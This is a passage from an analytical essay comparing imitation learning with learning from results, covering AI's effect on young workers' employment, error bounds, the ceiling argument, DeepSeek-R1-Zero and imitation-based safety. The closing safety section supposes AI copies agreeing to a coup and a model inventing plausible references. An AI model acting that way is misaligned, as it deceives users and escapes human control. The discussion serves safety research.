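4. Engineers, managers and governments all have stronger incentives to replace workers than is good for society.
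5. Left alone, therefore, an economy may settle into a state in which most people are powerless and have no means of improving their position.

Brynjolfsson supports the first premise with the example of jet engines. They made pilots far more productive, and demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He also thinks that replacing workers creates less wealth in the long run. If Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and effortless bloodletting, but no modern medicine. For the third premise he points to free trade. Economists proposed compensating the workers who lost by it, but the winners did not keep the bargain once they had grown powerful.

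He supports the fourth premise with several familiar temptations. A professor who needs a project can always ask a student to make a machine do something people already do, since their doing it proves it is possible. Wages are the largest item in most companies' budgets. In 2021, the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

The first premise has a gap. A machine can replace a worker without resembling one, as long as it produces what the employer was paying for. Pocket calculators took over a good deal of clerical arithmetic without passing for clerks. Superhuman ability also does not guarantee that workers gain. A bulldozer, one of Brynjolfsson's own examples of augmentation, does what no one with a shovel can do. It raises the value of the driver's time, but a contractor may need only one driver where he used to need fifty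 diggers. Imitation can also help people, since a program that could pass for a Frenchwoman would be an excellent conversation partner for someone learning French. The economic argument is therefore against replacing workers, and it counts against the imitation standard only to the extent that pursuing imitation leads to replacement.

### What has happened to employment

If the first two premises are right, employment or pay should fall most in occupations where people use AI to do the work outright. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They reported a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for changes at each firm.

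Their August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses a simpler comparison and follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were about 89 in the more exposed group and 110 in the other by the end, a shortfall of 19 per cent. The shortfall had been 15 per cent a year earlier.

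Older workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Firms hired fewer exposed young workers but did not dismiss more of them.

The most direct test of Brynjolfsson's argument uses data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its chatbot Claude by whether the person hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Occupations one standard deviation higher in handing over tasks had about 10 per cent lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. Collaborative use had no clear relation to young workers' employment, but was associated with slightly higher employment growth among workers over 40. The first premise predicts this pattern, although the usage data cover only one company's product and Claude itself classified the conversations.

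The second premise has less support so far. If workers are losing bargaining power, their pay should fall, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Pay may be slow to adjust, and data on base pay leave out bonuses, shares and people who were not hired.

Critics have offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The updated study accounts for this using estimates of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths narrows only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Those estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss the effect on office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked, which is harder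 for the critics to explain.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work, which may make employers reluctant to hire beginners. In their data from online professional profiles and job advertisements, the link between AI and hiring weakens considerably when they control for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the payroll records and still found a gap of about 15 points.

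Education is the most serious rival explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to about 9 points, and in a larger sample of firms it falls to about 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps something else went wrong for young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or perhaps AI does best at what universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect being studied. These data can't show which is right.

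Two further problems concern the size of the effect. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. The researchers estimate that the fall since the 2020 peak was about 30 points, 13 of which reversed the boom. A national survey also shows a much smaller gap than the payroll records do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13 in the payroll sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update, adds that the estimates that allow for conditions at each firm have become more sensitive to technical choices.

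Results from other studies are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. Humlum and Vestergaard summed up their results in the title of a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. I think prospects have worsened for beginners in exposed office jobs, and AI is probably part of the reason. The evidence does not yet show the general loss of bargaining power that the Turing Trap requires.

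### One technology with two uses

Even if engineers accept the whole argument for building machines that help workers rather than replace them, they can't tell from a design alone which kind they are building, because the effect also depends on demand for the work. Suppose a company employs ten people who each answer 100 customer questions a day. It buys a program that drafts replies, and each person now answers 200. If customers still ask 1,000 questions a day, the company needs only five people. If quicker and cheaper answers attract more customers and the total rises to 2,400 questions a day, it needs twelve.

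The employment evidence fits this reply. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model, so the distinction is between uses of one product. A single use can also help one worker and replace another. When a senior programmer has a model write the routine code she used to give a trainee, the model extends her abilities and eliminates the trainee's job. That would explain why firms are hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff.

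A machine's design still affects how much it helps people. A program that shows a doctor why it suspects a tumour is easier to work with than one that only gives its conclusion, and a company that prices software by the number of workers it replaces will presumably build something different from one that sells to the workers. But help to people cannot serve as a test like the imitation game or ARC-AGI, because it cannot be scored by examining the machine alone.

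Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that substitutes and complements are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory, so he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies. He compares two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second pays no payroll tax and has no workers to pay income tax, so the government collects much less from it. Taxing work less relative to capital would narrow the difference without requiring officials to decide which machines count as augmentation.

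## Learning from human examples and learning from results

In imitation learning, a system learns to reproduce what people said or did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, the system acts for itself and is trained on the results of its actions. The difference matters to anyone who holds the imitation standard, because copying people may limit a machine to human ability. If it does, a developer who wants a machine to be better at mathematics than any living person will have to stop copying people at some point.

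### The imitation objective

An imitation learner starts from a list of examples, each recording a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. Training adjusts the system's parameters, θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

L(θ) = Σ log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability the system gives to the person's action, and the sum is over all the examples. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word (or part of a word).

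Suppose that 70 per cent of people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra, and the other 30 per cent with Sydney. If the model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the rest, its average score is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q). Using natural logarithms, this is −0.69 when q is 0.5, −0.61 when q is 0.7, and −1.39 when q is 0.99. The best possible score is at 0.7, where the model makes the mistake as often as the writers do. A model that was 99 per cent sure of the right answer would score worse than one that gave each city an equal chance, because its score would be so low whenever somebody wrote Sydney.

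The objective therefore trains the system toward the human distribution, including its errors. But the system resembles different humans in different situations. Writers who have just cited an atlas probably get the capital right more often, and a well-trained model will also be more accurate after the same opening.

### Small errors over a long task

A good score on this objective does not guarantee good performance on a long task. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of her driving contain few examples of how to steer away from a ditch. If a machine that learns from the recordings drifts slightly to the right, it will soon be somewhere she never went and have no examples to copy.

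Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert in the situations that the expert meets, let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the total expected cost, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

A learner might have an error rate of 0.001 on a task of 100 steps. If each error spoiled only the step on which it happened, the learner would lose 0.1 steps per run on average. The bound allows a loss of 10 steps, a hundred times as much.

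The worst case arises because an average error rate does not specify when the errors happen. In a 100-step run, a learner might have a 10 per cent chance of slipping on the first step and none afterwards, which averages 0.001 per step. If a slip at the start ruins the whole run, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps. If slips are instead equally likely at every step and the first one ruins everything after it, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also caps the loss at the number of steps in the run.

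As a remedy, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose letting the learner act during training. The expert says what she would have done in each situation the learner got into, the researchers add her answers to the examples, and the learner trains again on the whole collection. They call the method DAgger and tried it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. If ε now measures errors in the situations the learner meets, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a mistake that takes three steps to put right, the bound in the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.3. When mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves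 that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert as it goes.

A language model trained on human writing can compound its own errors, because every word it writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. How badly they compound depends on whether it has learned to recover from them. People's writing does contain corrections and second thoughts, though published proofs usually leave out the false starts. Learning from results removes the mismatch between the situations a system is trained on and the ones it later creates, because it practises in the situations its own actions produce.

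### The ceiling argument

Compounding errors can make an imitator worse than its teachers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also doubt that imitation can make it much better than them. The argument of Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, runs as follows:

1. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will.
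2. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what people now understand, so existing human data cannot contain them.
3. Asking people to rate the machine's actions in advance does not solve the problem, because the machine cannot discover a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.
4. A machine that acts and observes the consequences produces fresh data, and the data improve as the machine does.
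5. Imitation alone will therefore probably not produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, and further progress requires learning from experience.

The first premise is more about how long progress will last than how far it can go. Silver and Sutton say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurements.

The second premise is close to true by definition, since people can't write down knowledge that no one has. But the conclusion requires a stronger premise, because new knowledge can be derived from what is already written. A theorem that no one has proved may follow from textbook axioms, and mathematics students who have read only old proofs sometimes find new ones. Human data also include measurements of the world as well as opinions. A chemist who writes down a boiling point has read it off a thermometer, so a model that predicts such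 numbers well must have learned some chemistry as well as the habits of chemists. Whether imitation has a ceiling depends on how far these abilities extend beyond the examples.

To illustrate the third premise, Silver and Sutton compare an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with a person who eats the cake. Both are human, but only the person who eats the cake reports a result. Silver and Sutton call a reward that measures consequences "grounded". The premise goes too far if it means that people can never recognize an idea better than their own, because many readers can spot a good joke that they could not have written. The premise is much stronger for ideas whose merit appears only after somebody tries them. Many Viennese doctors in 1847 would have given a low rating to a machine that told them to wash their hands before delivering babies, but fewer deaths on the ward would have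 shown that the advice was good.

Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning. A machine trained to copy human thought and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. This is a persuasive argument for experiments, but it does not show that a machine must learn from scratch, since Newton also learned from other people's books.

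### AlphaGo Zero and the human-trained network

Go is an unusually clean test of the argument. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from the games of strong human players before it practised against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., Nature, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and was given only the rules.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position as input, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore likely continuations and compute improved move probabilities. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities toward those of the search and its estimate toward the actual result. The first adjustment uses the same log-probability objective as imitation learning, but the network imitates the search instead of a human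 expert. The search usually plays better than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, which in turn improves the search.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human experts' games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

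This supports the ceiling argument for Go, but Go is an easy case for learning from results. The rules decide the winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly, whereas crops take time to grow and patients take time to recover. Self-play also produces a winner to learn from in nearly every game, even when both players move at random. Silver and Sutton concede that systems of this type did not progress from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

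A program can learn mathematics partly from results, since a computer can check a formal proof, but human examples help it start because writing symbols at random will almost never produce a valid proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. Silver and Sutton report that it then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

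### Chess players who outplay their teachers

A model trained only to imitate people can also outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games, with each model seeing only games between players rated up to a set limit. The models learned to predict the next characters in a game's written record, without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The models trained on games between players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

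The gain depended on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the system chooses each move with its predicted probability. Close to 0, it nearly always chooses the most probable move. For example, five weak players might each find the right move 40 per cent of the time in some position and otherwise play a favourite blunder, different for each player. A model trained equally on all five gives the right move a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder 12 per cent. At a temperature of 1 it plays no better than they do, but near 0 it nearly always plays the right move, because that is the most common choice across the five players.

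Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. If every expert contributes equally in every situation, a perfect imitator that samples from its predictions at a temperature of 1 earns the average of the experts' rewards, so it can never beat the best of them. At a low temperature it can, if the most popular action is better on average than the best expert's actions. But if all five chess players had the same favourite blunder, it would win 60 per cent of the vote, and at a low temperature the model would play it every time. Similarly, the model that predicts 70 per cent of writers will say Canberra becomes reliable at a low temperature, but if most people wrote Sydney, it would consistently give that wrong answer.

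The chess results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points for the average move, but by more than 5 in some positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like an erratic player rated 1500, but that players rated 1500 and 2000 differ in more than how erratic they are. The stronger group's moves in common positions also varied less, so a vote had less disagreement to resolve.

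*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from: averaging, selecting the right skill for the situation, and generalizing beyond the skills of any single expert. A model could rely on botanists for plants and lawyers for contracts, and so know more than anyone in either profession. It might also combine their knowledge to answer a question about seed patents that no botanist or lawyer could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues studied these effects with simulated experts and found that several kinds of diversity in the training data help produce them.

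The ceiling argument is therefore wrong if it means that an imitator cannot outdo any of the people it learned from. But Silver and Sutton mainly claim that systems trained on human data cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The chess example does not refute this, because the players collectively already knew how to avoid the blunders. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their averaging effect is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not. Combining skills is a more promising way past this limit, since the answer to the seed question might be new to everyone.

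### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from results

A language model can learn from results wherever a computer can check its work. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, mathematics and programming became central to the training of reasoning models partly because answers and tests provide such checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model, R1-Zero, learned roughly as follows:

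1. DeepSeek began with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that had learned to predict text.
2. The model received a problem with a checkable answer, along with an instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer.
3. It wrote a group of different attempts at the same problem.
4. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between the required markers.
5. Training made the words of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.
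6. The updated model then went on to more problems.

The method, called GRPO, scores an attempt by comparing it with the rest of its group. If r is the attempt's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 each while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then adjusts the log-probability of the words in each attempt in proportion to its advantage, within limits that prevent any single update from being too large. Imitation learning raises the log-probability of everything the human wrote, while GRPO raises or lowers the log-probability of the model's own writing depending on the result.

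In its January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers, the same sort of vote that helped the chess models, raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes what DeepSeek called an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had already written, often after a word such as "wait". The model was not learning from human-written solutions at that stage of training.

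But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, since the rewards covered only correctness and layout. To fix this in the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first added thousands of human-style examples of reasoning in a conversational style. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes the later stages. After another round of learning from checkable results, DeepSeek kept the best of the model's own answers, mixed them with other material, and trained the model to imitate the resulting set of about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that people would prefer.

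R1-Zero is sometimes described as a product of pure reinforcement learning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) uses the phrase to mean that DeepSeek did not first train the base model on worked examples. But the base model had already learned language and a good deal of mathematics by imitating text. Turing's example of a child who has to discover a poem by guessing shows why this matters. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, whereas a learner can learn something from every word of a worked solution. An automatic check also rewards whatever passes it, even if that is not what its designer wanted.

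### New ability or better aim

If R1-Zero learned its mathematics by imitation, reinforcement learning may only have taught it to use what it already knew. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

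An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Before training, a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it has an 80 per cent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem has risen from 5 to 48 per cent. But with a hundred attempts per problem, the untrained model would solve 99 per cent of the problems on average, and the trained one only 60 per cent.

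Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the base version of a model with 32 billion parameters led the trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, continued training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

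Lucky guesses could have produced the base models' late lead, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Results were similar in programming, where guessing is even less likely to succeed because a program has to pass every test. Base models also sometimes reflected on and revised their reasoning, so the behaviour in the "aha moment" may not have been new.

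By contrast, training a small model to copy the reasoning of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation, widened the range of problems it could solve. In these experiments, imitation added abilities, while learning from results made existing ones more reliable, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the ceiling argument. However, the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned partly from results. Distillation can pass on a stronger model's abilities, but it doesn't explain how that model acquired them.

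The training can still be useful despite these findings. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use if there is no way to identify the correct attempt. If a computer can check every attempt, the base model's wider range has some practical value, but running it 256 times takes a lot of computation.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the theoretical reason for expecting a limit to learning from results. The model learns from its own attempts, so if none of them succeeds, it gets no reward to learn from. GRPO reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, so a group of eight equally bad attempts leaves it nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, more than 99.9 per cent of groups of eight will contain no success.

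The same paper nevertheless argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. It proposes that the training improves small skills the model already uses with some success, and that these skills then combine into long chains of reasoning that were previously absent. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its reliability to 90 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in eight. The model could already do each step, but before the practice its complete solutions would have been too rare to appear in any realistic experiment.

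Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so in principle it could already produce almost any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random words would also form the right reasoning eventually, so they base their case on numbers of attempts that are practical to run. By that standard, a model gains a new ability when its chance of success rises from one in a million to one in eight.

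*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title and credits a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, finds some agreement between the sides. Reinforcement learning mostly makes success more reliable where the base model already succeeds, but it may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's competence.

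Yue and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. They suggested that the models might need better exploration and longer interaction with an environment. Their results are good evidence that a higher score doesn't always mean a new ability, but weak evidence for a permanent limit on what this kind of training can teach.

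### Whether reward is enough

Silver and Sutton had made a broader claim in *Reward is enough* (2021), which they wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. As Sutton words it in his lecture slides, "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The paper attributes abilities as different as echolocation in bats, whale song and tool use in chimpanzees to different rewards in different environments. They argue that even a simple goal requires many skills if the environment is complicated enough, since an animal that only needs to find food must still see, remember, plan and avoid being eaten.

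The hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, we can explain an ability by saying what reward it helps to obtain. This may be true of bats, but an engineer who knew it still wouldn't know how to build one. In the stronger form, which *Welcome to the Era of Experience* gives in a footnote, intelligence can emerge naturally from maximizing reward. Bats are doubtful evidence for that, because natural selection produced echolocation over many generations and no individual bat learned it from scratch by trial and error. Even if the stronger form is true, learning from reward could require more experience than anyone can provide.

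In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to a different part of the hypothesis. They accepted that intelligence may involve maximizing rewards but denied that a single number can represent all of them. Animals and people pursue several goals at once, and Vamplew and colleagues wanted machines to keep a separate score for each goal. They also argued that a single reward, even if it could produce general intelligence, would create too great a risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

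A machine that plans somebody's week might score each plan for exercise and for sleep. Plan A scores 10 for exercise and 0 for sleep, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 4 and 4. Most people would choose C, but no weighted sum of the two scores will select it. With equal weights, A and B get 5 each and C gets 4, and with any other weights either A or B does even better.

A single reward can represent this preference if it is the lower of the two scores instead of their sum, in which case C wins by 4 to 0. But somebody has to find the right formula before training, and a user who later cares more about sleep may need another one. With separate scores, the machine can change the trade-off without relearning everything.

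Silver and Sutton's later proposal partly answers the objection. They admit that a machine pursuing one fixed signal would not seem to suit users with different goals, so they suggest a second neural network that turns the user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and it would adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied. The machine still maximizes a single number at any moment, but people can correct how that number is calculated. Silver and Sutton say this would allow gradual correction of a badly chosen reward, but does not guarantee success.

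### Silver's attempt to start without human data

In January 2026, Silver left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. He told Wired that human data were like a fossil fuel that had provided an amazing shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves would be like a renewable source. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* repeats the remark.

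Ineffable uses no pre-training and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, its investor. This goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience* required. That paper aimed to combine the breadth that systems gain from human data with the capacity for discovery that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, had shown in chess and Go. It also praised AlphaProof, which had human proofs to start from.

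*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round in April, the largest of its type in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The funding, the computing deal and the hires are not evidence that Ineffable's method works, and AlphaStar itself began by imitating recorded human games.

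A learner that starts from nothing needs tasks on which a complete beginner sometimes succeeds, and it needs harder ones as it improves. Self-play in Go provides both automatically, because the opponent is always about as good as the player. Chemistry has no such opponent, so a machine that mixes chemicals at random may take a long time to find its first useful drug. It also cannot complete the trials overnight, and Silver and Sutton themselves expect this kind of delay to slow learning from physical experience.

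## Whether imitating people makes machines safer

Some researchers favour imitation because they think it makes machines safer. A machine that copies people should stay within the range of what people do, whereas one that learns from results may achieve them in ways that no person would consider.

### The argument from human restraint

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this idea to human extinction. They observe that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who had it would let everyone die. A machine that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Stated more generally, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

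1. People very rarely take catastrophic actions.
2. A good imitator takes each action about as often as a person in the same situation would.
3. Therefore, a good imitator very rarely takes catastrophic actions, and its risk is close to a person's.

A good average score in training does not establish the second premise, because the imitation objective barely penalizes small errors in the probabilities of actions people almost never take. Suppose a person would take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. This error lowers the imitator's average log-probability score by only about 0.001. But over a thousand decisions, the person has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking that action at least once, and the imitator has a 63 per cent chance.

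### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that guards against such errors by asking the human when it is unsure. At each decision it does the following:

1. It starts from a list of models of the human, each of which gives a probability to every possible action. A model's weight rises when it predicts the human's choices well.
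2. It keeps only the leading models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
4. It acts with those lowest probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability, θ, to ask the human to choose.

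For example, an imitator has to answer a customer's complaint and has two leading models of the employee it is copying. The table gives probabilities in per cent.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offer a refund | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Apologize | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Threaten to sue | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Ask the employee | – | – | 30 |

The imitator never threatens to sue on its own because, if model A is right, the employee would never do so. More generally, as long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the human would. Asking the human adds at most θ times the human's own probability of taking that action, so the total chance of any action is at most 1 + θ times the human's. If θ shrinks quickly enough, events should unfold much as they would have with the human in charge.

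Cohen and colleagues prove that θ shrinks. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so the questions become rarer, although they may never stop. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading group is at most α/w, where w is the model's starting weight. Another theorem bounds the probability of a bad event under the imitator, given its probability if the human had acted throughout, and this bound approaches zero as the human's probability does. Earlier theorems covered only tasks that restart, but these also cover tasks that don't, such as driving when a crashed car is not replaced.

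The researchers illustrated the method with a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four features such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching his tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or for roughly one recommendation in 25, and no client left.

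The theorem about bad events guarantees much less than this performance suggests. In an easy case with two possible actions, 100 decisions, a true model that starts with half the total weight, and α = 0.05, the formula gives a limit below 1 only for events that would have a probability of less than about 10⁻⁹²³ under the human. The theorem therefore shows that a cautious imitator is possible in principle, but engineers could not use it to certify one. It also requires the list to contain an exactly correct model of the human, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible.

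### Copying someone with different abilities

A machine that imitates people as well as it can may still not do what anyone wants. In *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. He thinks this approach fails when the machine and the human have different abilities, though he finds it more sensible than it first appears. For instance, if the user is bad at a task, the machine can imitate a user who has help from another machine.

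His example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95 per cent of the time, taking about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can knock them over exactly as the human does. Stacking them slowly never matches the human's behaviour, while always knocking them over matches it 5 per cent of the time. By many natural measures of resemblance, the best imitation is therefore to fail every time, even though the user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

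A similar choice may arise with language models. If a scholar seldom admits ignorance in print, a model that has learned his style but not all of his knowledge may resemble him more closely when it invents a plausible reference than when it admits ignorance.

Christiano's remedy, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to do the task in a way the machine can copy. He imagines a human called Hugh, a machine called Arthur, and a second machine, Eva, who guesses which of them produced each piece of work. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. With the blocks, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then succeed by imitating him. Arthur can learn only tasks that he and Hugh can do in ways Eva cannot tell apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur will not learn to move at all.

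Christiano finds the scheme reassuring because Arthur tries only to win the guessing game, not to bring about any result in the world. Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task. But the scheme takes a lot of Hugh's time, and Eva must be able to recognize success, which is harder for a medical diagnosis than for a pile of blocks.

### What people do with power

The argument's first premise is that people rarely cause catastrophes, and Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to extinction. But people often lie, steal and bully, and a machine that faithfully imitated an embezzler would presumably steal too. A developer can choose better people to copy, but even they may behave badly under pressure or when they gain power.

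The historical evidence for the premise is also ambiguous. Nobody has taken over the world, partly because few people want to and partly because nobody has been able to. An imitator should share people's reluctance, but it may have the ability they lacked, because software can run faster than a person thinks and anyone with enough computers can copy it.

A million copies running at a hundred times human speed would do 100 million years' worth of thinking each year. Eight billion people already do eight billion years' worth, so the copies would add only about 1 per cent to the opportunities for somebody to do something terrible. The greater danger is that the copies would all have much the same character. Human conspiracies often fail because someone refuses to join or tells the police. If one copy decided that a coup was justified, the others might well agree.

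A contributor to the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* shares the concern that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them may not be either. There is no record, for example, of how a decent accountant behaves after learning that she exists as a million copies, each thinking a hundred times faster than her employer. The theorem about bad events does not help here because it assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it.

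### Hidden goals inside an imitator

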